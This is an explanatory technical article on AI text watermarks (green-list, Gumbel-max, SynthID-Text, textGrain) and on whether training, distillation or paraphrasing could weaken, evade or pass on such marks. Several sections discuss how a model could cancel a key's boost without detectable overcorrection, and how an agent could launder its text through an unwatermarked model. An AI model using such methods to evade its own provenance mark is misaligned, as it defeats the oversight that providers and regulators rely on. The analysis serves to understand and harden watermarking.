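# Could training teach AI models to evade or strip their own watermarks?

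## What is a text watermark, and where does it act?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording of machine-generated text. Readers don't notice it, but someone with a secret key can run a short calculation on the text to tell, with a known risk of error, whether a particular language model probably produced it. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini assistant since at least 2024. Its main competitors waited until European Union rules on marking AI-generated content began to apply in August 2026. That month, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models would carry a watermark. In October, Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that OpenAI would add one to text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, beginning in Europe. In *Our approach to EU text provenance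 rules*, OpenAI called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

The way language models are trained may limit watermarking. Training gives a model its abilities, but it can also produce unintended habits. Could it teach a model to write text that evades the model's own watermark, or erase a watermark that the model once carried?

Whether training could teach a model to evade or strip its own watermark depends on where the watermark acts. Most commercial watermarks act outside the model, in the program that picks each word from the options the model supplies, and retraining the model doesn't change that program. Some experimental watermarks are inside the model, in its weights, the numbers that training changes. A model trained on another model's watermarked text can also pick up a faint copy of the watermark, even if nobody intended it.

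### From probabilities to words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the logits, while the sampler has no weights and does not learn.

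Anthropic illustrates the draw with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The model gives almost no probability to "sugary" and a fair amount to both "overcast" and "grey", and a random number determines which of those two appears. Watermarking replaces that random number with one that anyone holding the key can recompute later. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays out as it would have anyway, but someone who knows pi can tell from the list of moves where they came from.

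This only works where the model has a choice of next word. Entropy measures how much choice there is. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible word, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Two equally likely words give one bit. If one word has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, and the sampler will nearly always pick the first word whatever random number it uses. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable word is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect the choice there.

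Some kinds of text have more entropy than others. Anthropic expects less watermarking in computer code than in other writing, because code often has to be exact. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replying to a reader under the post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, thought most code had plenty of entropy once you count variable names, spacing and the choice between "a+b" and "b+a". Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce entropy further. So training can weaken a watermark applied by the sampler without changing the sampler itself, by leaving it fewer real choices.

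### The green list

Two early schemes supply most of the ideas in later ones. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the one that is easier to follow. Before each token, the sampler does four things:

1. It feeds the previous token through a secret hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but comes out the same every time.
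2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, containing a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and draws a token as usual.

The tokens that the hash function takes as input are called the watermark window. The window is one token long in the basic scheme and often three or four in later schemes.

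Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against a red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If one green and one red candidate each start at 50 per cent, the boost raises the green one to 88 per cent. If the green one starts at 1 per cent and the red one at 99 per cent, the boost raises the green one only to about 7 per cent, so the model still nearly always produces the red one. The scheme therefore affects the choice of token much more when candidates have similar probabilities than when one dominates.

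Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that bans red tokens. It gives a stronger signal, but if "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model has to write something else.

### Detection as a statistical test

Detecting a green-list watermark doesn't require access to the model. The detector uses the key and the preceding token to rebuild the green list at each position in the text, then counts how many tokens are green. It then calculates how unlikely that count would be under the null hypothesis that the writer knew nothing of the lists.

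Take a text of T = 200 tokens and a green share γ of one quarter. A writer without the key lands on green about a quarter of the time, so chance predicts 50 green tokens. Suppose the detector finds G = 80. The usual statistic measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = (80 − 50) / √37.5 ≈ 4.9

The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least this high by chance. For a z of 4.9, the normal curve puts it at roughly one in two million. The false positive rate describes the detection rule rather than a single text. It is the share of unmarked texts that the detector will flag, and whoever runs the detector fixes it in advance by choosing a threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In the example, a text needs at least 75 green tokens to be flagged.

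These figures slightly understate the chance of a false positive. The normal curve only approximates the count, and an exact binomial calculation for 80 green tokens out of 200 gives about two in a million, four or five times the first figure. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the z-score yields more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. Repetition causes a larger error. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

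A low false positive rate can still mean many wrong accusations when watermarked text is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which one in a thousand is watermarked. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the watermarked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others will produce about 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than half of its alarms will be correct.

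*BiMark* (2025) notes that the p-value reflects false positives, while the number of marked texts the detector misses depends on the entropy of the model's output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured both kinds of error on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, generated by a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a green share of one half and a δ of 2. The marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. At the threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4 per cent of them. It caught all 375 that remained when the researchers excluded the quarter with the lowest entropy. The misses were typically passages the model had memorised and was reproducing nearly word for word, which left no real choice of tokens.

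### Gumbel-max

Aaronson developed the other early scheme at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 and described it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. It never became a paper, and OpenAI's leadership decided against using it. Aaronson says they mostly feared losing customers to a competitor that did not watermark. Researchers call the scheme Gumbel-max, after a probability distribution used in one formulation of it. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, gives the clearest full statement of it.

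Here the sampler boosts nothing. For each candidate token v, it feeds the key, the window and the token itself into a pseudo-random function, which returns a number R between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key these numbers look like pure chance. The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave that token. Suppose "grey" has p = 0.8 and "overcast" has p = 0.2, and the keyed numbers come out as 0.5 for "grey" and 0.9 for "overcast". Then "grey" scores 0.5^1.25 ≈ 0.42 and "overcast" scores 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so "overcast" wins despite its lower probability. Had its number been 0.8, it would have scored 0.33 and lost. An unlikely token needs a very high R to win.

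The exponent 1/p makes each token win with exactly the probability p that the model assigned it. If R is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that R^(1/p) falls below x is x^p. A token with probability p wins with score x if its own score lands at x, which has density p·x^(p−1), and every other token's score falls below x. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance that all their scores fall below x is x^(1−p). The product is p·x^(p−1)·x^(1−p) = p for every x, and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives p.

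To detect the mark, the key-holder recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text each term averages 1 and the total follows a gamma distribution, so the p-value is exact, whereas the green-list test's was approximate. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have high R, which makes the terms larger. If every step is a choice between two equally likely words, the average term is 1.5. Two hundred tokens would then total about 300, which is seven standard deviations above the unmarked average of 200 (the standard deviation is 14). A token to which the model assigned probability 1 contributes 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text. In general, according to Sander and colleagues, the expected total over T tokens is at least T plus about 0.64 times the entropy of the text, measured with natural logarithms.

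The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. A reader asked Aaronson how detection could work on a passage copied without its prompt, since the probabilities would then be different. Aaronson replied that solving this was the main technical point of the scheme, and that the keyed numbers depend only on short runs of tokens, which are copied along with the text.

With Gumbel-max, the key and the window fix every R, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. If a window repeats within an answer, the sampler uses the same numbers again and favours the same next token, which can trap the text in a loop. Most of the newer schemes are designed to restore some variety without losing too much signal. TextSeal, for instance, switches at random between two keys.

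### Tournament sampling and textGrain

Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a different method in SynthID-Text, the scheme used in Gemini and the basis for Anthropic's scheme in Claude. The sampler draws a pool of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round it pairs the candidates, and a keyed function, different in every round, gives each token a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value advances, and the sampler chooses at random if there is a tie. The final winner becomes the next token. If half the probability lies on tokens that score 1 in the first round, a winner of that round scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do. The detector averages these values over all tokens and rounds and checks whether the average is higher than expected by chance.

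Google's researchers generally used a window of four tokens and 30 tournament rounds. Carried out literally, 30 rounds would need 2^30 candidates, about a billion, but an equivalent calculation works on the whole list of probabilities at once. Each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less. The tournament slowed generation by 0.57 per cent on one of their test models.

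OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, uses the key to settle a fixed fraction of the uncertainty, or entropy, in each choice. Fresh randomness settles the rest, so repeated answers still vary. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) prove in *TextSeal2* that any scheme which leaves the model's probabilities intact on average can gain no more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. With SynthID-Text and textGrain tuned to equal variety, they detected 89 per cent of 200-token answers from each, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

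That parity may not last once people edit the text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, model a long text of n tokens in which only a share of about n^−p still carries the mark and the room for choice at each position is about n^−q. They show that Gumbel-max remains detectable as long as 2p + q is below 1, whereas the basic version of textGrain needs 2p + 2q below 1. For 10,000 tokens and q = 1/4, the smallest detectable share is about 3 per cent for Gumbel-max and 10 per cent for textGrain. These are rough estimates from a theory about very long texts, not measurements. They suggest that two marks of similar strength in fresh text can differ considerably in how detectable they remain after partial damage, which is the kind of damage training might plausibly cause.

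### What "distortion-free" promises

The green list shifts the model's probabilities, and researchers call such schemes distortionary. Gumbel-max, textGrain and SynthID-Text (with two contestants per match) are distortion-free, meaning that, averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it.

Dathathri and colleagues distinguish two forms of the guarantee that watermarking doesn't distort a model's output. The weaker form covers each token on its own, while the stronger covers a whole answer. The stronger form fails if the same window of preceding tokens appears twice in an answer, because the watermark then reuses the same random numbers. The usual fix is to switch the watermark off whenever a window recurs. Google tested the stronger form on Gemini's users, comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down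 ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, both well within chance.

So these watermarking schemes don't seem to make the prose worse. According to Aaronson, this is because nearly every answer was already a random draw from an enormous number of about equally good answers, which leaves a watermark plenty of room to steer the choice.

A distortion-free watermark's preferences for certain tokens cancel out only when averaged over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key, or a handful, for millions of answers. Under any one key, the watermark always favours the same tokens for a given window. A single reader will never see enough text to notice this pattern, but a model trained on a great deal of such text might learn it. This is why a distortion-free watermark can still pass from one model to another.

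### Three places where a mark can sit

All the schemes above are sampling watermarks. Aaronson described Gumbel-max as a wrapper over the neural network that never goes inside it, and Dathathri and colleagues stress that SynthID-Text leaves training alone and changes only the sampling step. Whoever runs the sampler therefore controls whether the text is marked. If a company serves its model from its own computers, users get marked text and cannot opt out. If it publishes the weights, anyone can load them into an ordinary sampler and generate unmarked text. Even in hosted products, the mark can depend on sampling settings. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that six of its older models may not reliably carry the mark under non-default settings.

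A sampling watermark is not stored in the model's weights, so training cannot delete it, but training can change the probabilities the sampler uses to choose words. The worry is that a model might somehow learn probabilities that cancel the watermark or leave the sampler too little choice to embed it.

With a weight watermark, the developer instead trains the model so that its own probabilities are already shifted the way a watermarking sampler would shift them. Any ordinary sampler then produces marked text. This suits models with public weights, where the developer controls only the weights. Phan and colleagues place such schemes in a broader family of marks tied to the model, which also includes signatures hidden in selected weights. An owner checks those signatures by inspecting the model, and they leave no trace in its text. Phan and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, merging with other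 models or adversarial distillation can weaken marks of this family. A weight watermark is vulnerable because the model learned it in training, and further training can change what the model learned.

An inherited mark also sits in the weights, but nobody designed it for the model that carries it. It appears when a developer trains a new model on text written by another company's watermarked model. Researchers call watermarked data "radioactive" when training on it leaves a detectable trace. The first company still holds the key and may want the trace to survive as evidence of copying, while the new model's developer may want it gone. Even if the trace is weak in any one answer, the first company can pool thousands of answers to get convincing evidence.

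### Two neighbours: style detectors and signed metadata

The term "AI detector" often refers to a style detector, such as the commercial service Pangram, which is different from a watermark detector. A style detector has no key. It is a classifier trained on examples to recognise how AI-written text tends to read, including its favourite words and stock constructions, so it can be used on text from models that don't add a watermark. But its error rate can't be calculated exactly, because it doesn't use a secret random number that human text would be independent of. Dathathri and colleagues note that such classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may flag writing by certain groups, such as non-native speakers, more often.

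Style detectors and keyed watermark detectors also fail for different reasons. A model that drops its verbal tics may evade a style detector without changing any of the keyed numbers behind its words. Switching off the watermark in the sampler defeats the keyed detector but leaves the style unchanged. An experiment in which a model learns to evade one kind of detector is therefore weak evidence about the other.

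C2PA, an open industry standard for signed metadata, attaches a cryptographically signed note to an image or other file, recording what made or processed it. The note is stored alongside the content and doesn't change it. The note is hard to forge, but converting the file or taking a screenshot discards it, and text pasted into a web page has no file to hold a note. Training a model doesn't affect the note, because separate software writes it after the model has finished generating the content.

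### The kinds of training that could matter

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these training methods. A developer takes a working model, shows it prompts with the desired answers, and adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable given the tokens before it. Developers use it to teach a format, a subject or a tone. The model moves towards the regularities in the example answers, including ones the developer cannot see. It may also drift away from behaviours that the examples do not exercise.

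Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Often the student does supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote, but it can also learn from the teacher's judgments or from its full list of probabilities at each step. A sampling watermark acts after the teacher computes its raw probabilities, so the teacher's text carries the mark but those probabilities don't. An outside company that buys answers from a commercial model usually gets only the text.

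Reinforcement learning gives the model no example answers. The model writes its own, something scores them, and the training raises the probability of answers that scored well. In several of the experiments on evasion the method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer gets what the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines as its advantage:

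Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the answers' advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes every token of the first two answers more likely in its context and every token of the last two less likely. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, training caps how much any single update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalizes the model for moving far from a reference copy.

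GRPO compares rewards only within a group of answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers earn the same reward. *OR Else* (2026) lists group size and reward diversity among the factors that determine how informative the comparison is. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often sample far more answers per prompt than with related methods for the same reason. The rewards can come from any source, such as a program that checks a sum. A watermark detector can also supply them, provided that some of the model's answers already score lower on it than others.

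## Can a model learn to defeat a watermark applied to its own word choices?

The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all act in the sampler, so a model could weaken them only through the probabilities it supplies. It could put so much probability on one token that the key rarely changes the choice, which ordinary training already does to some extent by accident. It could also learn which tokens the key makes more likely and lower their probability in advance, but that would require information a model doesn't normally get.

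### How much evidence a choice provides

The Gumbel-max detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − R), where R is the token's keyed number. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to k tokens. The sampler picks the one with the highest R, which also has the highest score, so the expected score is the average maximum of k unmarked scores.

These scores behave like the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random after a year on average. With k bulbs lit, the first failure comes after 1/k of a year on average and the next after a further 1/(k − 1). Once only one bulb is left, it burns for another year. The longest-lived bulb therefore lasts, on average,

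1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

years. That makes the expected score 1.5 for two equally likely tokens, 2.08 for four and 2.93 for ten. With a single possible token it is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

In most real choices, the options aren't equally likely. *TextSeal*, by Sander and colleagues, gives the distribution of R for a winning token of any probability p. From that distribution, the token's average score is the same sum with k = 1/p, extended smoothly to values that aren't whole numbers. Averaging over both possible winners gives the figures below. These figures and the example that follows are derived from the published formulas rather than measured.

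| Probabilities of two candidate tokens | Average score | Excess over unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.05 | 0.05 |

A model can weaken the watermark without becoming certain of its word choices. Moving from even odds between two words to nine to one removes about half of the evidence from that choice.

If a 400-token answer contains 100 even two-way choices and the context forces the other 300 tokens, its expected total score is 450. Unmarked text of the same length averages 400, with a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The excess of 50 is therefore 2.5 standard deviations, which about one unmarked text in 130 would reach by chance. If further training fixed the outcome of half of those choices, the excess would drop to 25, or 1.25 standard deviations, which about one unmarked text in nine would reach. A detector with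 a false positive rate of 1 per cent would catch about half of the answers before the training and roughly one in eight after it.

More text makes up for the loss. The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the noise grows only with the square root of the length, so 1,600 tokens from the retrained model would bring the excess back to 2.5 standard deviations. A provider that can pool many answers from one account therefore loses much less of its ability to detect the watermark than a teacher with a single essay.

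### Does reinforcement learning remove choices?

Training often lowers a model's entropy, at least in mathematics and programming. Developers train models for these subjects with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and the reward depends only on whether it is right. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies consistently find that entropy falls rapidly during GRPO-style training.

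If a model already prefers one wording, that wording appears in most of its correct answers, so GRPO reinforces it most often and the preference grows. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an analysis by Cui and colleagues that ties the change in entropy to this pattern, measured as the covariance between a token's probability and the size of its update. Later work has added other causes, including premature confidence at a few important decision points.

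The process partly limits itself. *STARE* (2026) describes its late stage, in which a model's answers to the same prompt become so alike that further training achieves little. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities the model samples from, only delays this. Developers therefore have their own reasons to prevent this loss of variety, and they do so by loosening the caps on certain updates, training only on high-entropy tokens, or rebalancing good and bad answers. By keeping answers varied, they also preserve room for the watermark, probably without thinking about it.

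Average entropy is a crude guide to what a model has lost in training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that average entropy didn't consistently track reasoning performance in training runs on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A fall could mean that the model was making fewer errors, that it had dropped redundant wording, or that it had lost other correct ways to solve a problem. These changes would affect a watermark in much the same way, because a choice between "hence" and "therefore" can carry the watermark just as well as a choice between two proofs. Training that removed only redundant wording could weaken a model's watermark without making the model less capable.

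How much weaker the watermark becomes is an open question. These studies looked at reasoning in maths and code, and an essay or a letter has many more acceptable wordings than a proof. A direct test would measure the same watermark's strength on the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning.

### Weak marks in code, mathematics and short facts

Comparisons between kinds of text at least show how much low entropy can weaken detection. Bahri and Wieting (2025) tested several sampling watermarks on two instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, and sorted the prompts by the entropy of the answers. "Where is Mount Whitney?" leaves a model less freedom than a request for a dreamy haiku about a nearby trail. For the fifth of prompts with the lowest-entropy answers, watermark detection alone classified 75 per cent of texts correctly.

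Newer schemes have the same problem. In *TextSeal2*, Sander and colleagues set the false positive rate at one in a thousand. Their scheme detected about 90 per cent of 200-token answers to everyday questions. On short programming problems, it detected 55 per cent of answers at 256 tokens, compared with 50 per cent for SynthID-Text and 46 per cent for their reconstruction of textGrain. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it detected only 41 per cent of answers even after 2,048 tokens.

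Long chains of reasoning also contain less evidence of a watermark than their length suggests, because they often repeat phrases that the detector counts only once. Sander and colleagues found that 16 per cent of positions in long reasoning about everyday questions repeated an earlier window, compared with 34 per cent in reasoning about code.

Commercial watermarks are not much stronger than they need to be. Rijo reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. A model update that halved the number of real word choices would lower that figure considerably.

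But the detector can improve as well. Most of the noise in the 400-token example comes from the 300 forced tokens, which carry no evidence. A detector that could ignore them would measure an excess of 50 against a standard deviation of 10, or 5 standard deviations instead of 2.5. After the training it would measure 25 against about 7, or 3.5 standard deviations, which is still better than the ordinary detector's 2.5 before training. Real detectors approximate this by using a second language model to estimate the entropy at each position and giving low-entropy tokens less weight. In *TextSeal*, using a small compressed model for this improved the median p-value from about one in 60,000 to one in 1.6 million. The estimates might be less useful for a heavily trained model, though, because the second model could estimate high entropy where the trained model no longer has an open choice.

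Bahri and Wieting improved detection by adding a style detector. Combining its score with the watermark score raised accuracy on the lowest-entropy prompts from 75 to over 95 per cent. But the style detector's error rate is uncertain, so the combined test's error rate is too.

A loss of entropy may weaken some schemes more than others. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee measure the room for choice as one minus the probability of the most likely token, and ask how small it can get before a watermark in unedited text becomes undetectable. For the basic version of textGrain, the limit falls as one over the square root of the text's length. For Gumbel-max, it falls as one over the length. Ignoring constants, in a text of 10,000 tokens textGrain's watermark is detectable only if the most likely token's probability stays below about 99 per cent, while Gumbel-max's can still be detected at 99.9 per cent.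 Gumbel-max loses this advantage if its detector just adds up the scores, as it usually does. A better test would look for the occasional improbable token with a very high R.

They also construct a variant of Gumbel-max that preserves as much variety as textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain doesn't. So the loss of detectability comes from how textGrain divides up its random numbers, and OpenAI could probably reduce it without making answers more repetitive.

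### Could a model learn the key and lean against it?

A model that knew the green list could easily counteract a green-list watermark. If the sampler adds 2 to the logit of every green token, the model could cancel the boost by subtracting 2 from the same logits. Gumbel-max is harder to counteract. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally suitable and their keyed numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. The sampler would pick "overcast" unless the model raised the probability of "grey" above about 87 per cent.

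A model that overcorrected for the watermark would also be detectable. If it always steered an even two-way choice to the token with the lower R, its average score on those choices would be 0.5, as far below the unmarked average as the watermarked average is above it. With 100 such choices in a 400-token answer, the total score would be 2.5 standard deviations too low, and a provider could test for that too. To avoid detection, the model would have to cancel the key's effect on its choices without reversing it.

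Learning the preferences is the harder part. The keyed numbers are pseudo-random, so knowing what the key favours after "cold and" doesn't help the model guess what it favours after "wet and". Without breaking the cryptography, the model couldn't find a general rule and would have to memorise the preferences window by window.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible one-token windows. The watermark's key favors some of the 50,000 possible next tokens after each window, which makes 2.5 billion pairs of window and next token. The common pairs appear constantly in ordinary prose, so a large model could plausibly learn many of them. With three-token windows, there are 50,000³, or about 10^14, possible windows. A text would need over 100 trillion tokens to include each of them even once, and one appearance shows only which token was chosen that time. Most of these windows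 never occur in real writing, but a few, such as "one of the", occur often. A model might therefore learn which tokens the key favors after stock phrases but not after other windows.

A longer window helps protect the key from being learned, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove by editing. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, a token still provides its original evidence only if it and its whole window survive. Treating words as tokens, that happens for 0.75², or 56 per cent, of tokens with a one-token window, and for 0.75⁴, or 32 per cent, with a three-token window. A provider can also change the key from time to time so that preferences learned from the old key no longer help, but the detector then has to check each text against several keys.

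Models can learn a watermark's keyed pattern from examples. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues trained student models to imitate teachers with three different sampling watermarks, and detectors easily recognised the watermarks in the students' text. But imitation moves a model towards that pattern, and moving it away would take a training signal that penalised marked text.

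An ordinary reward for correct answers doesn't teach a model to counteract its watermark. If developers leave the watermark off during training, its key has no influence on the answers. If they leave it on, good and bad answers both carry the watermark, and the reward doesn't depend on which tokens the key favoured. Training would push the model to counteract the key only if the reward included a detector's verdict or something correlated with it.

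Cryptographers have defined a stronger guarantee that would prevent a model from learning a watermark from examples. Under the definition in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), no efficient algorithm without the key can tell marked output from plain output. Training is an efficient algorithm, so it couldn't extract the pattern from such text. The schemes in commercial use don't provide this guarantee, because they reuse the same random numbers whenever a window recurs across answers. The guarantee also requires every stretch of text to contain enough entropy, so it doesn't help if the model's word choices become too predictable.

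### Why rewriting its own text doesn't help

A model cannot remove a sampling watermark by paraphrasing what it has just written, because the paraphrase goes through the same sampler. Any phrase the model keeps retains its old window and therefore its old evidence, and the sampler uses the key in choosing any new words. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark for the same reason, even if a person wrote the original. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) studies this effect as a way to watermark existing text by having a model rephrase it while a keyed sampler picks the words.

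Drafting the answer in hidden reasoning first wouldn't change this, provided the sampler also marks the reasoning, because copying the draft would carry its keyed word choices into the answer. If a provider marked only the visible answer, the model could copy an unmarked draft word for word, leaving the sampler almost nothing to choose. This follows from how the schemes work. Providers can prevent it by marking everything the model generates.

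Paraphrasing text with a second model, one with a sampler that adds no watermark, can remove the original mark. When Sander and colleagues had a language model paraphrase marked text, almost every watermark they tested disappeared, as they expected for schemes that work token by token. Any capable model with public weights can do this. An AI agent with access to other software could in principle send its text through such a model without any change to its own weights. If the second model has a watermark, the paraphrased text carries that provider's mark, which the first provider's key can't detect.

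*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) argues that this limit is acceptable because a robust watermark only has to make evasion about as much work as producing the text without the marked model. Someone with another model that can write the text equally well doesn't need the marked one. The argument is weaker when the second model can rephrase an answer but couldn't have come up with it. For example, a small open model may be able to reword a difficult legal analysis that only a much larger model could have written, which gives the user the larger model's work without its watermark.

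### Can a model recognise its own mark?

Outsiders can find out whether a model has a watermark. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Water-Probe, which relies on the same window always producing the same keyed numbers. The model is asked to write a fixed string of letters before it answers a simple question, such as naming a country with a large population. The string fills the window, so for a given string, the first word of the answer always comes from the same keyed draw. The test is repeated many times with different strings and similar questions. If switching from one string to another shifts the answers the same way for every question, the model probably has a watermark.

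Liu and colleagues measured how similar these shifts were, with 0 meaning no relation. Across four small models, the similarity was 0.02 to 0.05 without a watermark, 0.33 to 0.53 with a basic green list, and 0.75 to 0.91 with Gumbel-max and a one-token window. Gumbel-max was the easiest to identify, even though it is distortion-free when averaged over keys. This version of the test did not detect schemes that take their random numbers from a fixed list, independent of the preceding words, and they designed other prompts for those schemes. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) also shows that a customer can test for a watermark with only a limited number of queries.

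Both methods show that a watermark exists, but neither recovers the key, and both require someone to compare many answers. A model writing a single answer has much less evidence. It can compare the words the sampler picked with the probabilities it had assigned, but a distortion-free watermark picks improbable words no more often than ordinary random sampling does. Sander and colleagues tested this in *TextSeal2*, using a different key for each answer, and found that the picked tokens were on average as surprising under the model's own probabilities as those from an ordinary sampler. A model that hasn't already learned something about the key would detect nothing unusual.

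A model could still learn about its watermark by reading about it. Anthropic publishes a list of the Claude models whose text carries one, and later models may well have seen that list in their training data. Such a model could correctly say that its text has a watermark, but that knowledge wouldn't let it find the mark in a passage or predict which word the key will favour next.

Searches of research preprints found no documented case of a model recognising its own sampling watermark, or evading it without being trained to. The searches didn't cover news reports or the system cards that developers publish with new models, where an isolated incident might appear first. Outsiders have also had little chance to notice a case, because Claude's watermark dates only from August 2026 and Anthropic limits its detector to a private preview for regulators, researchers and some other organisations.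 Providers can check more easily, by running their own detector on new answers after each round of training to see whether the watermark has weakened.

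## Does a model trained on watermarked text inherit the mark?

A sampling watermark doesn't change the weights of the model whose text it marks, but it does skew the word choices in that text. A student model trained on the text usually learns some of this skew. If the watermark window is short and there is plenty of marked data, an ordinary detector can find the teacher's watermark in the student's own text. More often, the inherited mark is so faint that the key-holder needs the student's weights, or a very large number of its answers, to detect it.

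### Why imitation copies the mark

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to predict each token of the example text. The loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave it, and training changes the weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose a teacher gives "grey" and "overcast" equal probability after "cold and", and a green list with a two-token window and a δ of 2 favours "grey". The sampler then picks "grey" 88 per cent of the time. If the student gives "grey" probability p, its average loss at this point is

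−0.88 ln p − 0.12 ln(1 − p)

The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, the teacher's real probability, and falls to its minimum of 0.37 at p = 0.88. The student therefore has a lower loss if it learns the teacher's probabilities with the key's bias added than if it learns the teacher's probabilities alone.

Each training step raises or lowers a token's logit in proportion to the gap between the token's frequency in the data and the probability the student currently gives it. "Grey" appears more often in the watermarked text than an unmarked model would predict, so its logit keeps rising until the gap closes. The loss does not distinguish between preferences that come from the meaning of the sentence and those that come from the watermark key.

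Distortion-free schemes don't avoid this, because a provider uses only one key or a few. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, Gumbel-max under a single key picks the same one every time the window recurs, which is more lopsided than the green list's 88 per cent. In real text, the wider context changes the probabilities, so the same window doesn't always produce the same word, but the data still leans towards the words the key favours.

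### How complete the copy can be

Gu and colleagues' 2023 experiments come close to a best case for inheritance. The researchers had Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, generate 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these passages, had it generate 200-token passages with an ordinary sampler, and tested those for the watermark using the first copy's key. For unmarked text, the median p-value would be 0.5.

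| Scheme and window length | Teacher's median p-value | Student's median p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, no window (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, 1 token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, 2 tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max, 2 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max, 3 tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max, 4 tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

Within a scheme, the teacher's mark is about equally strong at every window length. The student's mark weakens quickly as the window grows, because long windows recur too rarely in the training data for the student to learn many of them.

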